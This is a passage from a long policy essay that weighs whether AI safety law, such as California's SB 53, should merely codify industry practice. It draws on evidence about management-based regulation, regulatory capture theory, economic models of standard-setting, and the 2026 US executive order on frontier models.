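
Schuett and colleagues' argument does not quite support SB 53, however. A duty to keep systems safe and secure applies even to a developer whose own framework promises very little, whereas codification in the narrow sense requires only what companies already do. They also assumed that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so they paired flexible duties with close oversight. SB 53 is flexible but provides rather little oversight. Their assumptions are also in some tension, because they take regulators to have limited expertise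 and information, yet judging a practice requires expertise too. They accepted that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions fail.

### A bird in the hand

The political argument concerns what happens if a modest bill fails. In June 2025, New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, but the governor had not yet signed it. Several writers who took catastrophic AI risk seriously still opposed it, or had opposed SB 1047 the year before. They complained of vague terms, badly judged penalties and under-resourced state enforcement, and preferred a uniform federal law.

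Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, replied that such complaints apply to any law, since all statutes contain some vague terms and all regulators have limited resources. Anyone who rejects a bill in the hope of a better one should be able to describe the better one and give a reason to expect it. Salib, a law professor who is generally sceptical of AI regulation, saw no such reason, because the Trump administration opposed AI safety rules and even four years is a long time in AI.

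The reasoning can be made more exact. Let b be the value of the modest law and B the value of a better one. If the modest law passes, a better one replaces it with probability q. If the modest law fails, the better one arrives with probability p. Ignoring delay, passing the modest law is worth

b + q(B − b)

and rejecting it is worth pB. With b = 3, B = 10 and q = 0.2, passing is worth 4.4. Rejection makes sense only if the chance of getting the better law that way exceeds 44%. If passing the modest law does nothing to reduce the chance of a better one, so that q is at least as large as p, passing always wins. Delay strengthens the case for passing, because the modest law starts to work at once.

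The argument therefore depends on whether modest laws make stricter ones less likely, which is an empirical question. It applies better to a state statute, which leaves other states and Congress free to go further, than to a federal statute that copied SB 53 and barred states from adding to it. Such a federal statute would lower q, perhaps by a lot, and Salib opposed a ban on state AI laws. The difference between the two kinds of law helps explain why Americans for Responsible Innovation could welcome SB 53 in California and reject it as a federal standard.

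The bill that Salib defended also went beyond writing existing practice into law. Besides publishing a safety protocol, developers would have had to adopt "appropriate" safeguards against unreasonable risks of disasters that kill over 100 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. So the essay supports passing an available law more than any particular level of strictness. Salib's expectation that states would copy a well-drafted law instead of each writing their own has held up fairly well. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that RAISE harmonises directly with SB 53.

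### What planning duties have done in other industries

All these arguments assume that a law can change what companies do without setting a required level of safety. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) provides evidence on this from outside AI. It studies laws that require a firm to analyse its own risks and plan how to reduce them, but don't prescribe a technology or a result. American food processors, for example, must identify the points in production where contamination can occur, set limits for each point, and record whether they keep to them. After the 1984 Bhopal chemical disaster, US federal agencies adopted similar requirements for plants that handle dangerous chemicals.

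*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) describes the chemical industry's voluntary version, Responsible Care, a trade association programme that requires managers to assess accident risks, write an emergency plan, train employees and inform their neighbours. It groups the programme with the accident-prevention section of the federal Clean Air Act because both address a firm's internal management. An AI developer's safety framework is a similar kind of plan, and SB 53 makes it a legal requirement, roughly as the Clean Air Act does with accident-prevention plans for chemical plants.

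Coglianese and Lazer thought that planning duties suit industries where the government cannot easily measure the harm it wants to prevent, and where firms or their technologies vary too much for a single prescribed method. Frontier AI seems to fit, because no one can directly measure the risk of catastrophe and, although the companies are few, their methods change quickly.

They also worked out when a firm will plan without being told to. Planning costs C and reveals a set of measures whose net payoff to the firm, M, is unknown beforehand. The firm therefore plans voluntarily only if it expects M to exceed C. Once it knows M, it carries out the measures voluntarily only if M is positive.

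| Expected payoff covers the cost of planning? | Carrying out the plan pays? | What the law has to require |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

In the second row, a duty to plan is enough, because the firm would never have looked for the improvements on its own but wants to make them once it has found them. Coglianese and Lazer thought the last row was probably the most common. It is also the natural assumption for expensive safeguards against harms that fall on others.

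A duty to carry out plans can discourage planning, as one of their examples shows. A firm sees a 10% chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so it expects to gain $100,000 and will plan if planning costs less than that. If planning also has a 10% chance of revealing a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the firm expects to lose $100,000 and prefers not to plan. A law that holds AI developers to their own frameworks gives them the same reason to investigate less and promise less. SB 53 counters this by requiring developers to publish a framework, but they can still fill it with promises that are easy to keep.

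Massachusetts's Toxics Use Reduction Act required plants that used large quantities of toxic chemicals to study how to use less and to have a state-authorised planner certify their plans. The plants did not have to carry out the plans or publish them. Even so, in a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of the plants reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since "some" may mean very little and many plants might have made the changes anyway.

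*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) offers a better test because it has a comparison group. Fourteen American states adopted pollution-prevention planning laws in the 1990s and the others did not. Bennear found that, among about 31,000 plants, toxic releases fell more at those required to plan than at the rest. The laws set no limit on releases, so the duty to plan seems to have changed what plants did. The gains may not continue indefinitely, since a plant can find its cheapest reductions only once.

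*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution-prevention programmes, also found that some of them cut releases, but warned that the reported figures depend on regulators' ability to verify them. Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, judged the benefits of such approaches real but too small or unreliable to make them "the mainstay" of environmental protection. On this evidence, it is reasonable to start with planning duties, but regulation should later go beyond them.

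The comparison with AI is loose because chemical releases are much easier to measure. A plant can report them in pounds every year, which lets a researcher compare thousands of plants before and after a law. The harm that SB 53 addresses is a rare catastrophe, and a year without one may reflect either safeguards or luck. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and most fall under the same few laws, which leaves almost no comparison group. A researcher could count tests, reported incidents or the pages in developers' frameworks, but a rise in reported incidents could mean either that models had become more dangerous or that developers had become more honest.

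Rules on chemical accidents and food contamination are closer parallels, and their enforcement record is mixed. Three years after fish processors became subject to the planning rules, most still had plans that did not comply. The Food and Drug Administration inspected each processor about once a year, and in about half of those inspections the product line it had chosen was not running. California would have so few developers to watch that it would not face the problem of having too many companies to inspect. Meat and poultry regulation is a more relevant warning. The Department of Agriculture kept inspectors at every plant, and they could tell whether a plant was following its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to tell whether the plan was any good.

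## How industry practice becomes the legal standard

Other critics see a close match between a law and industry practice as a sign of regulatory capture. A law that copies what companies already do costs them almost nothing, and it lets them tell the public that the state now oversees them and tell legislators that nothing more is needed. On this view, Anthropic's support for SB 53 counts against the law.

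These critics can cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which supervised the railroads. Olney wrote that the commission "satisfies the popular clamor" for supervision, although that supervision was almost entirely nominal. He expected the commission to adopt the railroads' view more and more as it grew older.

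A law can match industry practice for several reasons, not all of which involve companies influencing the law. Legislators may copy companies because nobody else knows the subject. An early investment by one company may make a stricter rule too expensive. A leading company may want the law to bind its rivals. Judges may come to accept companies' own procedures as compliance years after a law has passed.

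### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its best-known form in 1971, when he argued that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. His examples included state weight limits for trucks and occupational licences. Stigler thought that a policy's announced goals can be a poor guide to its purpose, so researchers should infer its purpose from who gained. By this method, a law that costs leading developers little and makes them look responsible seems like something they obtained for themselves.

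Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, thought this standard of proof was far too loose. They cited the economist Roger Noll's point that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some. They also discussed the economist W. Kip Viscusi's observation that large firms stopped asking for changes to American limits on workplace cotton dust once they complied. Viscusi presumed that the firms valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss replied that inertia, public support, or the general difficulty of changing American policy could also explain why the rule stayed the same. Even Olney's letter shows only that one interested observer expected the commission to favour the railroads.

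Their own definition of capture has three parts, and a critic must provide evidence for each:

- an account of the public interest that someone could challenge and show to be wrong;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A motive alone does not prove regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss accepted that their test might miss some real cases, but they thought false accusations were far more common. They also recognised that citizens and policymakers almost always have to judge on inconclusive evidence. A legislator who must vote this year could reasonably act on a strong suspicion, even if a historian would consider it unproven.

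Capture also comes in degrees. In the earlier example of three developers with safety efforts of 8, 6 and 2, a rule at 9 added 11 points and a rule at 6 added 4. If 9 was the right level and the companies lobbied it down to 6, the public would lose 7 points but still gain 4. If those 4 points are worth what the rule costs, Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the rule were abolished or replaced entirely.

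Stigler mainly had in mind rules that keep new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term corrosive capture for the opposite, when companies make rules weaker or cheaper to follow than the public interest requires. People who complain that AI laws copy industry practice usually mean this kind, and they want stricter laws. People who think AI laws protect large companies from small ones also complain of capture, but they usually want lighter laws or none.

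### Relying on companies for information

Policymakers often copy industry practice into law without any conspiracy. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that they know they lack expertise and seek help from people who have it, who in AI often work for the dominant technology companies. It describes regulatory capture as more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI.

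Suppose a legislator's staff want to require tests of whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. They ask what a good test looks like. Most people who have run such tests on unreleased models work for a developer or under contract to one, so they describe the tests they know. The staff write those tests into the bill, which then requires what developers already do, even though everyone answered honestly.

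The result is harder to judge when companies choose what to reveal. A developer might describe its cheapest test in detail but not mention a better one that its researchers tried and its managers rejected. Carpenter and Moss would want proof of this kind of intent before calling the result capture. They apply the same standard to cultural capture, in which regulators gradually adopt the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing.

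Legislators can depend less on developers by hiring people with technical experience, paying for outside research, or asking experts who don't work for developers to write the rules. This doesn't guarantee independence, since many outside experts used to work for developers or hope to in future.

### Voluntary action before a law

Companies can also influence a law by acting before legislators do. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models firms that restrain themselves so that consumers will not bother to campaign for regulation.

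As a simplified example, suppose a strict law would be worth 50 to citizens, but campaigning for it would cost them 20, leaving them with 30. The companies offer voluntary measures worth 31. A law would now add only 19, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so citizens don't campaign. They end up slightly better off than if they had won the law by campaigning, and the companies avoid the law.

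Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for this in American data on toxic chemicals. Firms cut their releases when the threat of regulation, measured by the membership of conservation groups, grew. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also fits. Thomas Lyon, one of Maxwell's colleagues on the study, wrote in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (Regulation, 2003) that the industry created the programme after the Bhopal disaster, when a survey showed that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco and nuclear power firms. One of the programme's main aims was to forestall government intervention.

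Lyon thought the public was unlikely to lose from this, because citizens who find the voluntary effort insufficient can still campaign for a law. That is less reassuring when citizens cannot see how good the effort is. If the measures in the example were really worth 10 instead of 31, a law would add 40 and the campaign would be worthwhile, but only people who knew the true figure would start one. Few people outside a developer would know how much its safety tests are really worth.

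*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes and then gave their views on regulation. Even relatively modest programmes made all three groups less likely to seek stricter rules, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. If the same is true of AI, a joint pledge like the one in Seoul would reduce demand for a law more than a single company's framework would.

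Early action by firms may prevent a law from being passed, and it can also weaken a law that does pass. In *Quality leadership when regulatory standards are forthcoming* (2000), Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell modelled two firms that sell products of different quality. In their model, if the high-quality firm can commit to a quality level before the regulator sets the minimum, the regulator chooses a weaker minimum, and society is worse off.

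In a simplified example, a regulator can set a safety standard of 6 or 8. Counting all benefits and costs, it values a standard of 6 at 24 and a standard of 8 at 30. Before it decides, the leading company builds its product to meet a standard of 6. Moving to 8 would now mean rebuilding, at an extra cost of 10.

| Standard | Value before the leader builds | Value after the leader builds for 6 |
|---|---|---|
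| 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 8 | 30 | 20 |

The regulator would have chosen 8, but now it chooses 6. The public gets 24 instead of 30, even though the regulator is honest and makes the best choice available at the time. Any rebuilding cost above 6 would have had the same effect. The regulator could have avoided the problem by setting the standard first, which is why Lutz and colleagues warned against long delays after a legislature asks for a standard.

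The companies have a financial reason to want the weaker rule. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, an earlier version of the same economists' model, a minimum standard makes both firms raise quality and cut prices. This benefits society as a whole but reduces the industry's profits.

In AI, current practice is more likely to become the legal standard where it is hard to change. A safety framework is a document that the company can revise in weeks, so a regulator who wants different tests has little rebuilding cost to worry about. Rebuilding data centres could be slow and expensive, so if a developer has just built some that can keep out criminals but not foreign governments, a regulator might accept that lower level of security.

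### When a leader wants a stricter rule

Doing more than the law requires can also lead to stricter regulation. *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance* (Denicolò, 2008) describes a regulator that wants to require a cleaner technology only if it is cheap, but does not know the cost. The regulator is initially pessimistic enough about the cost that, without new information, it would not require the technology. The two companies in the industry know the cost, and one can use the technology more cheaply than the other.

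One of Denicolò's numerical examples gives the following profits, rescaled here so that each company earns 100 without the rule.

| | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 |
| Rule, and the technology is cheap | 156 | 25 |
| Rule, and the technology is expensive | 127 | 14 |

The leader gains from the rule whether the technology is cheap or expensive, because the rule hurts its rival more. The regulator therefore has no reason to believe the leader's claim that the technology is cheap. But the leader can adopt the technology early, while its rival does not. In the example, this costs the leader nothing if the technology is cheap. If it is expensive, the leader's profit falls from 100 to 56 until the rule is in place.

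If the technology is expensive, a leader that bluffs by adopting it early gives up 44 now to gain 27 later. The bluff is worthwhile only if the later period matters at least 1.65 times as much as the present one, for instance because it lasts longer. Below that threshold, early adoption is reliable evidence that the technology is cheap, and the regulator responds by requiring it. Above it, the leader may sometimes bluff, and the regulator may sometimes impose a rule that does more harm than good.

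The American chemical company DuPont may have sent such a signal. It was the leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required a 50% cut in production by 1999. After new evidence of the damage appeared in 1988, DuPont volunteered to stop making CFCs by 1999, and in 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out by 2000. According to Lyon in Regulation, observers widely credited DuPont with motivating the tighter rule. DuPont had a substantial lead in making alternatives and gained the most from the rule.

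The oil company Arco did something similar in California. It developed a cleaner petrol in the 1980s and asked the state to base its new standard on that fuel, while the industry association strongly opposed the new rules.

In both cases, the leader wanted the new rule, which resembled what it had already done or promised. Stigler's method would suggest capture. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, the DuPont case would not count as capture, because Lyon judged that the environmental benefits of ending CFC production probably outweighed any loss of competition. A company can lobby for a rule and profit from it without the rule being against the public interest.

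The same final standard could result from a leading company stopping the regulator from going higher, as in Lutz and colleagues' model, or persuading it to go further than it had planned, as in Denicolò's. Telling which happened requires knowing what the regulator would have done without that company. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 does not fit either model well. The law may raise costs for developers with weaker safety programmes, but publishing a framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, so a large competitive advantage is an unlikely motive.

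### Do strict rules protect large companies?

Some critics fear that AI regulation will be too strict for small companies and will protect the largest ones. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator. It notes that frontier developers could gain a great deal of power over the regulatory system, and that capture can happen without corruption. Groups whose work AI threatens, such as lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, could also put pressure on the regulator. If those groups captured it, the rules could hold back useful AI rather than favor developers.

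Denicolò's second example shows how a strict rule can protect an established company. On the same scale as before, a newcomer must spend 90 to enter the market. Without the rule, it enters, and both companies earn 100. With the rule, the newcomer would earn only 77, less than the cost of entry, so it stays out. The established company then has higher costs but no competitor, and its profit rises to 172, so it would welcome the rule even if the rule did nothing for safety.

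The usual reply is that a law can exempt small companies. SB 53 reserves its main duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. If the rule in Denicolò's example applied only to the established company, it would help competition. The newcomer would enter and earn 127, and the established company's profit would fall to 56.

This reply works well against the charge that SB 53 shuts out start-ups, but less well when the same charge is made against some stricter proposals. If every developer had to prove that a frontier model is safe before releasing it, a newcomer with no safety department would find that harder than OpenAI or Google would. Exempting the newcomer would defeat the purpose if its model were just as dangerous. But anyone who can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford a safety department too. The delay in waiting for approval might matter more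 than the cost of the tests.

### The ratchet effect

Economists have a name for the worry that companies will volunteer less if their best practice may become compulsory: the ratchet effect.

Suppose a developer could add a safeguard that costs 2. If the safeguard stays voluntary, it attracts customers worth 3. If the law makes every developer adopt it, the safeguard no longer sets the company apart and brings in nothing extra. With a probability p that the safeguard becomes compulsory, the developer expects to gain

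3(1 − p) − 2

which is positive only if p is below one third. A regulator with a reputation for copying good ideas into law could therefore see fewer of them.

The calculation changes if the law would hurt rivals more than it hurts the developer. If the developer gains g from its rivals' higher costs when the safeguard becomes compulsory, its expected gain is

3(1 − p) + gp − 2

With g equal to 3, the developer gains 1 whatever the regulator does. With a larger g, it hopes for the law.

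*The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that announces a standard, lets companies invest in ways to meet it more cheaply, and then adjusts it based on what they achieve. A monopolist holds back because success would bring a stricter standard. When several companies compete, each also has a reason to innovate, because a stricter standard would hurt its rivals. This can offset much of the incentive to hold back, and a regulator that is free to change the standard may even get more innovation than one that must keep the standard it announced.

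In one of Puller's examples, some analysts claimed that car makers in the 1970s slowed their work on cleaner engines to delay emission standards. In a contrasting example, Whirlpool invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for stronger rules, and a competitor complained that Whirlpool was using regulation to its own advantage.

Regulators sometimes write rules that calculate future minimum standards from the products already on sale. *Ratcheting, Competition, and the Diffusion of Technological Change* (Amano and Ohashi, 2018) studies one such rule, an energy efficiency programme for televisions. Manufacturers knew in advance that the best current models would help to set the future minimum. A loose standard made it easier for a manufacturer to stand out, but a tight one could raise its rivals' costs.

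SB 53 creates an unusual version of this incentive. A developer that adds a promise to its framework takes on a new legal duty, at least until it revises the framework, but doesn't get the offsetting advantage of seeing its rivals' costs rise. A common standard based on the best frameworks would restore some of that advantage by binding rivals too.

### How courts come to accept companies' procedures

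Industry practice can also become the standard after a law has passed. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied this in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, and employers responded with grievance procedures, formal evaluations and policies against harassment. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe in *When organizations rule* (2011) how such procedures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and eventually in court. They call this legal endogeneity, meaning that the people a law regulates help determine what it means.

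When an employee sues over harassment, the employer may show the judge a written policy and a complaints office. A careful judge would ask whether the office investigates complaints properly and whether employees dare to use it, but a less careful one would treat its existence as evidence that the employer did not discriminate. If enough judges accept that evidence, having a complaints office becomes what the law requires in practice, although no legislator voted for that.

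*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* examined a representative sample of federal court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers did much better when judges relied on the presence of such procedures without examining them. This is a correlation, and some of those employers may have deserved to win because their procedures were good. Still, it is worrying that judges drew conclusions from procedures they had not looked at closely. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article about Edelman's later book, raises the useful question of when such symbolic procedures might work.

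Edelman's account differs from the usual account of regulatory capture because nobody needs to lobby for the outcome. Employers may adopt a procedure to look responsible, personnel managers may recommend it to one another, and judges may sincerely regard it as good management. Such a case could fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture because nobody intended the outcome, yet still leave employees with less protection than the law was meant to provide.

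The same could happen with AI safety frameworks. If a model contributed to a disaster and the victims sued for negligence, the developer could point to its published framework, its tests and its safety committee. A court that followed Learned Hand's reasoning in the tugboat case would ask whether those precautions were adequate, but one that behaved like the judges in Edelman's research might be satisfied that they existed. A statute that describes frameworks as best practice could make courts more likely to accept them without asking whether they were adequate, unless it also says that having a framework is no defence.

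The employment cases developed over decades, and courts have not yet produced a comparable body of decisions on frontier AI. Edelman's work is a reason to watch how judges and regulators use frameworks, and to write laws that require judges and regulators to look at results.

### Capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. The experts mainly feared that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily over others. As channels of influence, agenda-setting (influencing what policymakers discuss) came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. The interviews are evidence of where experts see a danger, but they cannot establish that companies captured a particular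 law.

In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators then dropped a proposed state agency and limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm had occurred. Anthropic later said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the law he signed a year later was weaker in several ways.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
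|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Not banned |
| Ability to shut a model down completely | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Reporting a safety incident | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days |

SB 53 also lost provisions in the legislature, including a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Late amendments narrowed its protection for whistleblowers, Winshell reported. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

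This history meets at most part of Carpenter and Moss's test. One possible measure of the public interest is the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, the experts whom Newsom had consulted. They wanted independent verification, so dropping the audits was a move away from their advice. Companies had also plainly tried to weaken SB 1047, but there is no evidence here that industry pressure caused the later changes to SB 53. Wiener may have dropped the audits to satisfy companies, to make a second veto less likely, because too few qualified auditors existed, or for more than one of these reasons.

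Newsom said he vetoed the earlier bill, SB 1047, because it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether people would use them in risky settings. SB 53 also focuses on the largest developers, so this objection cannot fully explain why he signed one bill and vetoed the other. One could reasonably suspect weak, corrosive capture, or an ordinary compromise in which supporters gave up some provisions to get the others.

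Companies also lobbied hard over the EU Code. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that large developers had privileged access, including their own workshops with the experts in charge, while other participants had far fewer chances to be heard. Meta publicly called the draft unworkable and refused to sign the final version.

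Even so, CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter went well beyond what the industry was doing. Privileged access may still have kept the Code from going further.

The EU case is also easier to judge, because the Code had to put an existing law into practice. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that one way to identify the public interest is to look at the statutes elected representatives have passed and ask whether special interests have moved policy away from the purpose of those statutes. This test does not help with SB 53, where the statute itself is in dispute. The EU's AI Act, however, already required developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A researcher could compare each draft of the Code with that duty and check whether the weakened passages were the ones developers had asked the drafters to change.

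## The case against requiring more than current practice

Some people think the law should copy industry practice simply because nobody has a better rule to offer. They can accept that AI is dangerous and that developers do too little, but they worry that a legislature that goes further now will probably require the wrong thing, and that officials won't be able to tell whether companies have complied. Some add that delay is expensive, or that courts can turn a light duty into a heavy one.

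### Do the measures work?

In late 2023, a group of Stanford lawyers and computer scientists examined whether four popular proposals for American AI regulation were feasible. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues assessed both technical feasibility, meaning that engineers agree on a way to carry out the proposal, and institutional feasibility, meaning that the government could run and enforce it.

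| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers may be unable to collect the information | Agencies need expertise to choose what to ask for and to verify the answers | A heavier burden on some companies than on others |
| Registration | The criteria may not track risk | Too many entries, evasion, poor coordination between agencies | Less independent evaluation |
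| Licensing | One standard has to suit every use of a model | Supervision and enforcement | Protection for established companies |
| Auditing | Auditors lack uniform criteria that they can apply | Auditors may not be independent | High cost |

A requirement that sounds sensible can fail, such as a rule that every AI system must explain its decisions. Existing explanation methods work poorly on the most advanced systems, experts disagree about which method is right, and adding explanations may make a system less accurate.

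A feasible rule can still fail to reduce the risk it is meant to address. In 2023, chatbots suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to students at MIT within an hour, which led to calls to restrict large models. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. They thought restrictions might push people towards smaller private models that the government cannot see, and leave gaps such as poor laboratory safety unaddressed. They also noted that in 2010 people feared synthetic biology would soon let amateurs build viruses at home, and no such disaster followed.

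One false alarm is weak evidence that the next will also be false. The hacking incidents in the Carnegie Endowment's 2026 report make it harder to call the danger speculative, at least for cyberattacks, but they don't show which safeguard would work.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) doubted that requiring models to pass safety tests before release would work, because the risks are so broad, people can use a model in so many ways, and the technology changes so fast. A model that passes every test might become more dangerous later, when a customer connects it to new tools.

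This objection is weaker for measures that somebody has already tried. For example, some developers let outsiders test their models, so legislators can at least ask what the testers found. Past rules for cars, workplace chemicals and oil tankers offer some evidence of how often regulated industries have been right to call a rule unworkable.

### Rules that outlast their methods

A good method can become a bad rule if the law fixes it in place. US hiring guidance treats it as a sign of discrimination when an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. According to Guha and colleagues, many companies adopted this rough guide as a target for their algorithms. They commonly met it by removing information closely correlated with group membership, which could include the best predictor of job performance.

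SB 53 has a fixed number of its own. It covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* points out that the efficiency of training often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a developer could match a threshold model four years later with

10²⁶ / 2³ = 1.25 × 10²⁵

operations, an eighth of the original amount. The new model would fall outside the law, while an older and less efficient one of the same ability would stay inside it.

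The policy researcher Dean Ball, who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, put the improvement at roughly 400% a year, which would produce the same drift in under two years. He also noted that many thresholds did not cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. He would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models.

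Despite the threshold, the libertarian Reason Foundation defended SB 53 because the law is narrow. It doesn't prescribe technical methods or require approval before release, so developers can keep experimenting while the state learns from their reports what goes wrong. Reason Foundation did worry that the reports could become a formality, since large developers must file a summary of their risk assessments every quarter even if nothing has changed. It accepted that useless reports might push legislators towards "heavier tools". This is a case for waiting to see whether the reports help California respond to risks before requiring more.

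### Who would judge compliance?

In 2023, Guha and colleagues thought that no US agency was well placed or well funded enough to audit AI systems. Ball doubted that Congress would fund such an agency. He cited the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the limits on AI chip exports that the United States introduced in 2022. The limits often had bipartisan support, yet the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly and relied on outdated computer systems.

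States may be in a worse position. While the legislature was considering SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Governor Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) that a state cannot do some of the necessary testing, which takes sensitive information and national security expertise.

A shortage of staff is a real reason not to pass a rule that nobody can check, but legislatures can ease the shortage. Ball himself acknowledged that the British and American AI Safety Institutes had, by most accounts, hired able experts despite the limits on government pay. There are also few frontier developers, so a regulator would need only a small number of very good people. A statute could postpone a duty until the regulator has hired them.

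### The cost of delay

If regulation delays AI, people wait longer for whatever AI can do for them, such as finding new drugs or diagnosing disease. A delay that affects only Western developers also lets others catch up, and Koonin called regulation with that effect "strategic abdication". He also thought AI companies could escape regulation more easily than banks, by moving abroad or publishing their models. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, which gives its supervisors power over it.

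Koonin probably overstated how easily a frontier developer could escape regulation. He wrote that a determined actor needs only a credit card and a cloud account, which may be true of a modest model. But Ball, who also opposes a central regulator, pointed out that the most advanced AI needs the most advanced chips, which are physical goods and among the hardest in the world to make.

The delay argument also depends on what the rule requires. A developer can publish a safety framework without delaying a release, but waiting for a licence could take months. Some demanding rules, such as requiring developers to secure model weights, might even help against China, because a developer's lead is worth little if a rival state can steal the weights. Koonin's own recommendations include securing them.

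### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump refused to sign a draft order on advanced AI in May 2026, citing the rivalry with China. According to Newsday, he said he did not want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026).

The order told federal agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

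All of this is voluntary, and the order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the order as a legal basis for licensing, but Congress could still pass a licensing law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the aim as more voluntary oversight without formal licensing.

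A 30-day review requirement could delay later models by much more than 30 days if staff can't use each model while it is under review. Suppose a developer builds four models in a row and submits each one. If its staff can use each model to help build the next during the review, every release comes only 30 days late. If they can't, each review may also delay work on the next model, and the fourth could come as much as 120 days late. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites an Axios report that the framework would limit employees' access to a model under review. Such a limit would reduce the risks of internal use, which many proposals overlook, but it could also make the delays accumulate.

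The arrangement may have side effects although it is voluntary. According to Fortune, some companies that publish their models' weights did not know whether they could take part, and feared that customers would prefer "government-approved" closed models. They couldn't check because the White House, which finalised the framework in August, had still not released it by 10 September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports. In a coalition letter on 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to publish it. Officials may learn a good deal about frontier models from a secret arrangement, but legislators and outside researchers get little information from it to help them judge whether the law should require more.

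Later that month, Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a second voluntary agreement. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The signatories accepted that it may make sense to write these steps into law over time. Opponents of early regulation prefer this order, with voluntary steps first and law later. If the companies keep their promises, outside audits will become current practice, and a law requiring them would no longer go beyond it.

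### Could a light duty grow in court?

Lehane also told Newsom that California should not inadvertently create a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". He did not name SB 53 or explain the comparison, but Albergotti (2025) did both in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*. CEQA, which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970, looked like a simple requirement that development not harm the environment. Albergotti blamed it for long legal battles that left the state struggling to build anything, including housing.

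The California Environmental Quality Act shows that a duty to study and report can become burdensome without any legislator voting for that. In 1972 the California Supreme Court extended the act from public works to private projects that need a permit. Opponents of a project can sue, arguing that the study was inadequate, and the delay may hurt the builder even if the builder wins.

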